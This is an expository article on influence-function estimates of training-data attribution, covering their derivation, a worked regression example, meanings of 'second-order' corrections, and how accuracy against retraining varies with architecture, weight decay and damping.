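# How reliable influence-function estimates are across architectures and training procedures, and what second-order corrections add

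## What an influence estimate predicts and how it is tested

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates how a trained model would differ if its training data had lacked one example. Measuring the difference directly requires a full training run for each example, to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. The influence function can be calculated without retraining, from the gradient of the loss on the example and the curvature of the training loss at the trained weights. Engineers use these estimates to find mislabeled training data and to trace a surprising prediction to the training examples that contributed to it.

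Jaeckel described a version of influence estimation in 1972, in an unpublished Bell Laboratories memorandum, and called it the "infinitesimal jackknife". Hampel introduced the influence function in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of estimators that a few bad data points cannot ruin. Cook (1977) and Cook and Weisberg (1980, 1982) made it a regression diagnostic for finding the data points that most affect a fitted line. Their datasets were tiny, and one example fitted 10 parameters to 24 observations. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to modern machine learning, including neural networks and datasets of tens of thousands of examples.

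*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) reports that influence estimates match the results of real retraining well for logistic regression but often poorly for neural networks. Knowing exactly what the formula approximates helps explain this difference.

### Deriving the estimate

Write L(z, θ) for the loss of a model with weights θ on an example z. Training on n examples finds the weights θ̂ that minimize the average loss

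R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

The leave-one-out effect of a training example z is the change in the model, or in its loss on a test example, that results from retraining without z. An influence estimate predicts that change.

Removal is all or nothing, and calculus needs a quantity that varies smoothly. So add an extra copy of the loss on z, with an adjustable weight ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimize R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

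The response function θ(ε) gives the trained weights as a function of the removal weight ε. At ε = 0, these are the original model's weights. Each example has weight 1/n in R, so at ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's term in R, and θ(ε) gives the weights of the model trained without z. The leave-one-out effect on the weights is therefore θ(−1/n) − θ(0).

At a minimum the gradient is zero, and this holds for every value of ε:

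∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this stationarity condition with respect to ε, and remembering that θ itself depends on ε, gives

[∇²R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket vanishes. What remains of the bracket is the Hessian H = ∇²R(θ̂), the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures its curvature. Solving for the derivative:

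dθ/dε at ε = 0 equals −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

This is the slope of the response function at its starting point. Following that slope in a straight line to ε = −1/n gives the estimated change in the weights:

θ(−1/n) − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The gradient measures how hard z pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian turns the pull into a distance, which is long in directions where the other examples put up little resistance. To get from the weights to the loss on a test example, apply the chain rule:

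estimated change in test loss = (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

A positive value means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z was helping. Sign conventions differ between papers, which causes confusion. Koh and Liang report the derivative for adding weight to z, which flips the sign, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) also use the adding convention in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, so a positive score there marks a harmful example.

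The formula is popular for two reasons. First, the part that takes the most computation, H⁻¹ times the test gradient, does not depend on z, so it can be computed once and reused for every training example. Second, the estimate is additive, so the standard way to estimate the effect of group removal, or removing several examples at once, is to sum their individual estimates.

### A five-point example

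A small regression illustrates both the formula and its error. The model is y = θx, with weight θ and loss ½(y − θx)². The training data are four points at (1, 0) and one at (2, 4), so the best fit is θ = Σxy / Σx² = 8/8 = 1.

Removing the point (2, 4) leaves four points that all have y = 0, so the fit moves from θ = 1 to θ = 0, a true change of −1. The influence estimate uses the gradient of the loss on (2, 4) at θ = 1, which is −(4 − 2) · 2 = −4, and the Hessian, which is the average of x², or 8/5 = 1.6. The estimate is (1/5) · (−4) / 1.6 = −0.5, which has the right sign but is half the size of the true change.

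The response function here is θ(ε) = (1.6 + 8ε) / (1.6 + 4ε). Halfway to removal, at ε = −0.1, the true value is 0.67 and the straight line gives 0.75. At full removal, ε = −0.2, the true value is 0 and the line gives 0.5. This gap is the linearization error, the error from replacing the curved response function with a straight line. It arises because the point (2, 4) supplies half of the total curvature, 4 out of 8. As the point's weight falls, the curvature falls too, so θ moves further for each equal reduction in weight, but the formula keeps using the curvature of the full dataset.

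The estimate is much more accurate for removing one of the points at (1, 0), because that point supplies only an eighth of the curvature. The estimated change is +0.125, and the true change is 1/7, or about +0.143.

Predicting the test loss adds a further approximation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) separates the two: the formula uses one linear approximation for the path of the weights and another for the response of the test loss to the weights. Their errors can add up or cancel. For a test point at (1, 0), the loss is ½θ². When (2, 4) is deleted, the estimated change in this loss is 1 · (−0.5) = −0.5, and the true change, from ½ to 0, is also −0.5. The two agree only because the errors cancel: the estimate moves θ half as far as it should, but it also ignores the flattening of the test loss as θ falls. If the test point is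 instead the deleted point (2, 4), the errors add up, and the estimated change is +2 while the true one is +6. A correct prediction of one test loss is therefore weak evidence that the estimate of the weights is right.

### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang state the conditions as a training loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point), and weights that sit at that lowest point. Each condition does a separate job:

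- A unique minimum makes θ(ε) a well-defined function. With many equally good minima, "the model trained without z" depends on where training starts.
- Convergence makes the gradient zero at θ̂, which is where the stationarity condition comes from.
- An invertible Hessian allows the last step of the derivation.
- A small change keeps the straight line close to the curve.

*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2018), a statistical treatment of the same approximation, makes the requirement of a small change precise. Its central condition limits how far any reweighting of the data under consideration may shift the average gradient, and an error bound follows from that limit. In the five-point example, deleting (2, 4) shifts the average gradient at θ = 1 by 0.8, and deleting a point at (1, 0) shifts it by 0.2. Deleting one of 50,000 examples usually causes a minute shift, so the estimate is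 most likely to be accurate for single deletions from large datasets.

Influence estimates can be inaccurate when the loss is not smooth, even if it is convex. Koh and Liang trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose hinge loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at a kink. The second derivative of this loss is zero on either side of the kink, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. The influence estimates were far too large. When Koh and Liang replaced the kink with a tight smooth curve in the influence calculation, without changing the trained weights, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true changes.

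Neural networks usually violate several of these conditions at once. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that a network with more weights than its data can determine has many optima and possibly a singular Hessian. It also notes that people normally stop training before convergence, when the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the training loss along one direction. If it is negative, the loss curves downward there, and the inverse Hessian then moves the weights in the wrong direction.

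The usual repair has two parts. One is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Let f be the network's outputs, J the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the weights, and H_L the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) gives the decomposition

H = average over examples of [ JᵀH_L J + Σⱼ (∂L/∂fⱼ) ∇²fⱼ ].

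The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps the JᵀH_L J part and drops the sum. This treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights near θ̂ but keeps the true curvature of the loss. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, neither H_L nor G has negative curvature. Each term in the dropped sum is multiplied by ∂L/∂fⱼ, so when the network fits every training example nearly perfectly, the sum is close to zero and G is close to H. In the five-point example, the output θx is linear in θ, so G equals H.

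G can still have zero eigenvalues, so the other part of the repair is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to G. The result, G + λI, is invertible for any λ > 0. Damping also shrinks the estimate. With λ = 0.4, the estimate for the point (2, 4) drops from −0.5 to (1/5) · (−4) / (1.6 + 0.4) = −0.4, further from the true −1. Bae and colleagues argue that for a damped, partly trained network the estimate approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which is the result of removing an example while penalizing changes in the model's other predictions and in its weights.

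### Four meanings of "second-order"

In research on influence functions, "second-order" has several meanings, and a reader who confuses them will expect corrections where there are none.

The ordinary influence estimate uses the matrix of second derivatives, H, and Bae and colleagues describe it as coming from a second-order Taylor approximation to the training cost. But it is a first-order approximation to the effect of removal, because doubling the removal weight exactly doubles the predicted change. The −0.5 in the example is a first-order estimate in this sense.

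Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, use the phrase for a longer series in the removal weight. They write the response function as

θ(ε) = θ̂ + ε θ⁽¹⁾ + ε² θ⁽²⁾ + …

and keep the ε² term, which the ordinary estimate throws away. For one example out of n they put the size of that term at the order of 1/n², which is negligible in a large dataset. For a group of m examples it is of the order of m²/n², and that can be large when the group makes up a good share of the data. The five-point example is unusual in that a single point already does so.

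Heo and colleagues keep the first-order estimate of the weights and expand the test loss instead. If removal shifts the weights by δ, their estimate of the change in test loss f is

∇f(θ̂)ᵀ δ + ½ δᵀ H_f δ.

H_f is the Hessian of the test loss, not the Hessian of the training loss that appears in δ. The quadratic part produces the interaction term, which makes a group's estimated effect differ from the sum of its members' effects.

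Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, define a Newton step as the removed examples' gradient multiplied by the inverse Hessian of the remaining data, whereas the influence estimate uses the Hessian of all the data. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, attribute the Newton step's better accuracy to this difference. Inverting the changed Hessian brings in every power of ε, so a Newton step is not equivalent to stopping the series in ε at any particular term. The naming is also confusing, because Koh and Liang call the ordinary estimate "a single Newton step", meaning a step that uses the curvature of the full dataset.

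### Comparing estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang tested their estimates by retraining. They began with logistic regression on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using 55,000 training images and 7,840 weights. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, computed the influence of every training image on it, and selected the 500 with the largest estimates. Then they retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes.

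Koh and Liang's neural network test is the most relevant to deep learning, but it was small. They used a convolutional network (a standard design for images) with 2,616 parameters and trained it on a tenth of MNIST because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. After 500,000 iterations the model had still not converged and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed each of the 100 most influential training images in turn, continued training for 30,000 steps each time, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss.

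That is a good result for a model that breaks the assumptions, but the test's design was favorable in two ways. First, Koh and Liang continued from the already trained weights, which is called warm-start retraining. Cold-start retraining, from the original initialization, could lead to a different minimum. Second, they tested only the examples with the largest predicted influence, which have the biggest effects to measure, so the test doesn't show whether the method can rank the thousands of ordinary examples. A figure of 0.86 for a network of this size is also weak evidence about a network with millions of weights.

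The 0.86 is a Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of predicted and actual effects divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the pairs lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it equals 1 whenever a larger prediction always goes with a larger effect, even along a curve.

Neither correlation measures whether the predictions have the right size. In the five-point example, the estimates for removing one point at a time are +0.125 four times and −0.5 once, against true changes of +0.143 and −1. Both correlations are exactly 1, yet the estimate of the largest effect is half its true size. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions leaves Spearman correlation unchanged, so dividing every prediction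 by 100 would not change the score.

The same thing happens on real data. For each of five datasets, Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of similar training examples, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and retrained logistic regression models without each group. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predictions were often far too small, because removing a large group also removes much of the curvature, just as removing (2, 4) does. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the ranking is poor, so the high correlations on these datasets don't guarantee a good ranking on others. A good ranking is enough for someone who wants a shortlist of suspicious training examples, but someone who wants to know how much a model's loss would rise without a certain data source needs the absolute error or the slope of predicted against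 actual effects.

In large networks, the effect of deleting one example can easily be smaller than the difference between two models trained on identical data with different random seeds. Averaging over many seeds reduces this noise. *LoRIF* (2026) reports such a test on GPT2-small, an early language model. For each of 50 seeds, the experimenters trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed used the same initialization and data order. The experimenters chose the 50 examples at random before computing any influence scores, which avoids the bias toward top-ranked examples in the 2017 test.

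Most recent work avoids single deletions and reports the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) introduced in *TRAK*. To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, all of equal size, train a model from scratch on each, and record each model's output on a test example. They then predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs across subsets, averaged over test examples. Park and colleagues recommend retraining 100 to 500 models.

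LDS is more practical than leave-one-out tests because changing a large share of the data produces an effect big enough to stand out from the noise, and the same retrained models can be used to evaluate any number of attribution methods. A high LDS shows that sums of scores rank large random changes to the data correctly, but not that the estimate for any single example is accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that one badly scaled score can lower the LDS, because it is included in the sum for every subset containing that example. A method might therefore rank most examples well one at a time and still get a poor LDS.

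Seed noise also lowers LDS, by an amount that Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) derived in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. Let v be the variance of a model's output across seeds, divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. With R retrainings per subset, noise divides the Pearson version of LDS by √(1 + v/R), no matter how many subsets there are. Vary and colleagues estimated v at 3.43 for a small image network (ResNet-9) on the CIFAR-10 dataset, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task. With the common choice of five retrainings per subset, a flawless attribution method would score about 0.77 on the image task and 0.98 with BERT. With one retraining, it would score about 0.48 on the image task.

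The number of subsets adds its own bias to the Spearman version. Vary and colleagues corrected for it and got the same accuracy from 32 subsets that ordinarily takes 96. Choosing between Pearson and Spearman made little difference by comparison, at most about 0.02 across the 220 settings they tried. Two methods with the same uncorrected LDS of 0.5, one on CIFAR-10 and the other with BERT, thus differ considerably in quality, and comparisons between architectures need to account for noise before attributing differences to the influence estimate.

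## Accuracy across network depth, width and type

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a network with 2,616 weights. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether such results hold for larger networks, using models that ranged from a single hidden layer of five units to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million weights. They concluded that influence estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. Later studies have mostly found that estimates for large image networks poorly predict the results of retraining, but they differ on whether depth or width is the cause.

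### From Iris to ImageNet

The smallest experiment used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. The small scale let Basu and colleagues compute and invert the Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps, picked the test flower with the highest loss, and selected the 16.6% of training flowers with the most influence on it. They removed these flowers one at a time, retrained from a warm start for 7,500 steps after each removal, and compared the change in test loss with the influence estimate.

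Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as network width (the number of units per layer) rose from 8 to 50 at constant depth. It also dropped considerably when the network was eight layers deep. The errors appear in the estimated weight changes, before test loss is considered. The estimated size of the weight change matched the actual size less closely as depth increased, and the gap was particularly large beyond five layers.

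Basu and colleagues tested standard image networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The networks included Koh and Liang's small convolutional network (CNN); LeNet, an early CNN with 44,000 weights; VGG13 and VGG14, which are plain stacks of layers; and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which add shortcuts that skip over layers. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and after each removal they retrained from a warm start for 6% of the original number of steps.

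The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median-loss image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median-loss image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
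| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The values in the highest-loss columns fall fairly steadily from top to bottom, but the table can't isolate the effect of depth because the networks also differ in their number of weights and in whether they have shortcuts. With only forty pairs, the correlations are also imprecise. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.22 runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, and the one around 0.51 from about 0.2 to 0.7. The small CNN's lead on MNIST is still clear, but the order of the other five networks is not. On CIFAR-10 the order also depends on weight decay. Without it, LeNet scored 0.09 and ResNet-18 scored 0.69 on the highest-loss image.

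Correlations were mostly higher on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Basu and colleagues suggest this is because CIFAR-10 is harder, so a network of a given size has fewer surplus weights. The explanation would fit their Iris result on width, but they did not test it separately.

Approximating the inverse Hessian may also account for some of the decline. The large networks required a randomized iterative approximation instead of the exact inverse. On Iris, where the two could be compared, the approximation lowered the correlation only slightly, though the drop was larger in deeper networks.

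The ImageNet experiment was the largest, with 1.2 million training photographs. Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and picked two test photographs at random. For each, they removed the 50 most influential training photographs one at a time, each time retraining for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training time. Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15 for both.

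However, this result is weak evidence about the influence estimates, because the retraining was too noisy to serve as ground truth. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two epochs on the full dataset, one test loss fell by 0.679 and the other rose by 0.066. Changes this large can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead for models this large.

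### The choice of test images and removed examples

Influence estimates for the same network can look reliable or unreliable depending on the test image. On a tenth of MNIST, the small CNN's Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across high-loss test images, a spread almost as wide as the gap between the small CNN and ResNet-50 in the table. Any value in the table could therefore have been quite different with another test image.

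Basu and colleagues partly addressed this by using several test images together. With eight images spread over the range of test losses, the small CNN had a Spearman correlation of 0.78. In a similar test, a ResNet-18 trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset had a correlation of 0.11. The gap between the small and large networks is therefore probably real, although the datasets also differed.

The correlations also depend on which training examples are tested. Basu and colleagues repeated the small CNN test with 100 training images from around the 30th percentile of influence scores instead of the 100 highest, and the correlations fell sharply. Some of this drop is expected, because scores in that region lie close together and a small error can reorder them. But the result supports the doubt about Koh and Liang's test, which also used only top-ranked examples.

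Bae and colleagues avoided selecting by influence altogether. They removed 20 training examples at random from a tenth of MNIST and compared the estimated changes in test loss with both kinds of retraining:

| Network | Spearman, warm-start retraining | Spearman, cold-start retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.58 | −0.08 |
| VGG13 | −0.51 | −0.07 |
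| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | −0.06 |

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. AlexNet is a convolutional network from 2012. With only 20 removals, a correlation must be above about 0.45 or below about -0.45 to differ significantly from zero, and none of the cold-start correlations is. The warm-start correlations do not fall steadily with depth, since AlexNet did better than the shallower LeNet and MLP.

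The cold-start column also casts doubt on a shortcut in the earlier work. Basu and colleagues found that warm-start and cold-start retraining gave similar weights and correlations, so they used warm-start retraining, which takes less compute, throughout. Bae and colleagues got quite different results from the two methods, at least for the MLP and AlexNet.

### Growing curvature as an explanation

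Basu and colleagues suggest that depth makes influence estimates less accurate by increasing curvature. On Iris, as they added layers, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose consistently and the estimated weight changes matched the actual ones less closely. They argue that higher curvature leaves a larger error in the Taylor approximation behind the influence estimate, and that curvature might give an upper bound on that error.

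The two trends do coincide, but a large eigenvalue can't be the whole cause. Take the five-point regression and multiply every loss by 100. The Hessian rises from 1.6 to 160 and the gradient for the point (2, 4) goes from −4 to −400, so the estimate is

(1/5) · (−400) / 160 = −0.5,

exactly as before. The true change is still −1. Curvature is a hundred times larger and the error hasn't moved.

The accuracy of the influence estimate depends on how much the curvature changes during the removal. In the regression, the curvature changes only because (2, 4) is gone, but in a network the Hessian can also be different at the new weights. A deep network with a high top eigenvalue may well also have a Hessian that changes quickly as the weights change, but the Iris experiment measured only the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalues usually affect the estimate more than the largest, because the inverse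 Hessian moves the weights furthest along the flattest directions.

As further evidence, Basu and colleagues report that stronger weight decay lowered the curvature of a deep network and improved its correlation. But weight decay adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so it also stabilizes the flat directions, which could explain the improvement.

### Repeating the Iris experiment 50 times

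Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random initializations. They varied the depth of networks with five units per layer and the width of networks with one hidden layer. Using analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain, they found no significant effect of depth or width on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the earlier finding to a lack of statistical testing.

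Their repetition is a real improvement, but they also changed the experiment:

- **Retraining.** After removing an example, they retrained only the last layer of the network.
- **Estimates.** They calculated influence from the gradients of the last layer alone.
- **Removed examples.** They removed the 40 training flowers with the highest training loss. Basu and colleagues had removed those with the most influence on the test flower.

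The change to retraining matters most because freezing the earlier layers makes the last layer a linear classifier on a fixed set of features. Its training loss is convex, and influence estimates work well for convex problems. Depth and width alter the features, but removing training data doesn't change them, so there is little reason to expect deeper networks to do worse in this test. The result is good evidence about last-layer influence on Iris, but it doesn't refute a claim about networks in which every layer is retrained.

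The paper is also inconsistent about curvature. According to the text, the top eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, but the caption of the corresponding figure reports no difference. If the text is right, curvature grew without reducing accuracy, which is evidence against Basu and colleagues' explanation, at least for the last layer. If the caption is right, curvature stayed about the same, so the experiment didn't test the explanation.

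Epifano and colleagues also tried two ways of making networks less sensitive to their random start. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points in training. It clearly improved the correlation for networks trained without weight decay but had little effect on those trained with it. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. These networks had the most accurate influence estimates in almost all the Iris settings. Epifano and colleagues attribute this to averaging and stronger regularization.

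The stability on Iris and the Bayesian advantage both disappeared in larger models. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues switched to removing the 40 most influential training images and ran each test 10 times. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, not for LeNet or VGG13, and the Bayesian version was no better than the other large models. Basu and colleagues had reported better results for LeNet, with correlations of 0.51 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

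Epifano and colleagues doubt the retraining test more than the influence estimates. During retraining on Iris, the test loss settled smoothly to a new value. On MNIST it fluctuated, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum and that the "true" effect of the removal was partly an artifact of the optimizer. They also show two cases with the same Spearman correlation of about 0.85. In one, the estimated and true effects match closely after rescaling, while in the other they differ greatly.

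An experiment in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) supports the suspicion about noise. It removed single examples from a concrete-strength dataset, retrained an MLP, and compared the outputs with predictions from a related estimator that differentiates through the training run. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs but rose with averaging over more seeds. A near-zero correlation from one run per removal, as in much of the work on large image networks, could therefore come from either a bad estimate or a decent estimate compared with a noisy target, and those experiments don't provide enough information to distinguish the two.

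### Varying width and depth in larger MLPs

Bae and colleagues split the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining into separate sources, including linearization error. They trained MLPs on a tenth of MNIST, varying the width from 16 to 8,192 with two hidden layers, and the depth from 1 to 15 hidden layers at a width of 1,024. They measured each source by how far it moved the network's outputs on the training data.

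Linearization error fell as the networks got wider. This fits earlier work showing that a very wide network's outputs are close to linear in its weights over the range the weights move during training. Depth had no strong relation to any of the sources of error.

The result on width is compatible with Basu and colleagues' finding that wider networks did worse, because linearization error was only a tiny part of the total disagreement in these MLPs. Reducing it further barely improves the match with retraining, and the larger sources of disagreement could still grow as width increases. Bae and colleagues also measured distances between outputs, while Basu and colleagues measured how well the estimates ranked a few top examples.

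In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) did far more retraining per network than any of these studies, so their evidence is the least noisy. They trained small MLPs on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets containing half of the data and trained on each subset with 50 seeds, which took about 5,000 training runs. They scored the estimates with LDS.

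At a width of 16, increasing the number of hidden layers from one to four and then eight lowered LDS for every version of the Hessian tested, including the full one. Widening a single hidden layer from 32 to 128 units made much less difference. These results support Basu and colleagues on depth but not on width.

Hong and colleagues found that layers become more strongly coupled in deeper networks, meaning that changes to the weights of different layers move the outputs in similar ways. Many approximations that reduce the compute needed for the Hessian ignore this coupling, so they lose accuracy with depth. The full Hessian includes the coupling, so this can't explain why it also did worse in deeper networks. Incomplete training might be part of the reason. Networks of all three depths trained for 100 epochs, so the deeper ones may have been further from convergence, and in the eight-layer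 network LDS was higher after longer training than after 10 epochs.

### Transformers

Transformers, which current language models use, have had fewer tests of this kind. Bae and colleagues tested a two-layer transformer trained on newspaper text for 10 epochs. Its linearization error was about 5.0, compared with 0.001 or less for all their other networks. The raw numbers aren't comparable, because a language model has many more outputs. But the transformer's error was about 9% of the gap between cold-start and warm-start retraining, whereas for the image networks on MNIST it was well under 0.1%. The straight-line approximation may therefore cause more error in transformers than experiments on image networks suggest, though one small model is weak evidence.

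A different team has replicated at least one set of LDS values for GPT-2. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source library for data attribution, fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. For 50 test items, the LDS values were comparable to those in earlier papers, both for influence estimates and for methods that follow the training run. The replication covers one architecture and one task, so it doesn't show how the values would change with depth or width.

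In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked training sentences are the ones that taught the model a particular skill. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and trained matching models without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction. Where only the full model had learned the construction, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained it.

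In the largest model, the best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives like "The boy hurt himself". A simple keyword search found the reflexives every time. Some of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant, such as one about a boy hurting his knee, so the percentages understate how useful the rankings are. They also don't measure how accurately influence estimates predict the effect of removing training data.

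Training-set size made only a modest difference for most constructions, but results for reflexives were clearly better in the smaller runs. The largest run also used a bigger version of GPT-2, so the difference can't be attributed to network size alone. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single seed.

### Which architecture findings have been replicated

The best-replicated finding is that influence estimates agree poorly with leave-one-out retraining for standard image networks on MNIST. Three groups tested VGG13 on MNIST, using different methods to choose which examples to remove, and none found good agreement. Repeated tests also support the accuracy of estimates in very small networks, as long as only top-ranked examples are tested. Basu and colleagues again got good results with Koh and Liang's small CNN, and a small fully connected network was the only model that passed in Epifano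 and colleagues' larger tests.

The evidence that depth itself reduces accuracy is mixed. Basu et al. and Hong et al. found that accuracy fell with depth in networks with layers of about 5 and 16 units, but Bae et al. found no such pattern with layers of 1,024 units. Depth may mainly be a problem in narrow networks, but none of these studies tested this by varying depth and width together.

No one has replicated the finding that influence estimates are less accurate in wider networks, nor has anyone confirmed that growing curvature explains it. Epifano and colleagues found no significant effect of width, Hong and colleagues found a small one, and Bae and colleagues found that one source of error shrinks as width increases. None of these studies compared network types fairly, which would require training a convolutional network and a transformer of similar size on the same data, with enough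 seeds to average out the noise.

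## Accuracy across weight decay, stopping time and random seed

The same architecture can give good or bad influence estimates depending on weight decay, training time and random seed. Some of these choices affect the estimate, while others add noise to the retraining results that researchers compare it with.

### Weight decay

The weight-decay penalty is usually ½α‖θ‖², where α sets the strength, so the Hessian becomes H + αI. The added α matters most in nearly flat directions. If the curvature along a direction is 0.0001, the inverse Hessian multiplies the gradient there by 10,000, so a tiny error in the gradient can cause a large error in the estimate. With α = 0.001, the multiplier falls to about 900.

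Damping also adds a multiple of the identity matrix, but only in the influence formula. Weight decay is part of training, so it changes the retrained model too. In the five-point regression, weight decay of α = 0.4 gives a fit of θ = 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8. Removing (2, 4) moves the fit to 0, a true change of −0.8. The gradient of the loss on (2, 4) is now −(4 − 1.6) · 2 = −4.8, so the estimate is

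(1/5) · (−4.8) / 2 = −0.48.

With weight decay, the influence estimate is 60% of the true change, compared with 50% without it. Damping of the same size gave an estimate of −0.4 when the true change was −1, which is 40% of it. Weight decay helps because the penalty remains after (2, 4) is removed, so that point supplies 40% of the total curvature instead of half.

Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five units on Iris. The Spearman correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001. The estimated weight changes were also much further from the actual ones. They got similar results with a smooth activation function, so the kink in ReLU, the usual activation function, is probably not the cause.

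For the image networks they used α = 0.001 throughout. These are the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, with decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
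| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Influence estimates were more accurate with weight decay for all six networks on MNIST, but for three of the five on CIFAR-10 they were more accurate without it. Each correlation comes from only 40 removals, though, and in a standard test for comparing two correlations, only the differences for the small CNN on MNIST and LeNet on CIFAR-10 are clearly larger than sampling error. The reversal for VGG13 could easily be chance, and the one for ResNet-18 is borderline. The benefit on MNIST is more convincing because it appears in all six networks.

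The best strength also seems to depend on the network. The small CNN's correlation began to fall once α exceeded 0.01. In a deeper network, raising α from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. A single value of 0.001 may therefore have been far from ideal for some networks in the table.

Basu and colleagues don't explain why too much weight decay hurt the small CNN. The regression example doesn't explain it either, because there a larger α always reduces the estimate's relative error. Strong weight decay may shrink the effect of every example until retraining noise hides the differences.

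### Choosing the damping

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, varied the settings of several attribution methods and measured LDS with 50 retrained models. They tested an MLP on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. In one case, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of influence estimates. A poor result in a single study may therefore be due to badly chosen damping.

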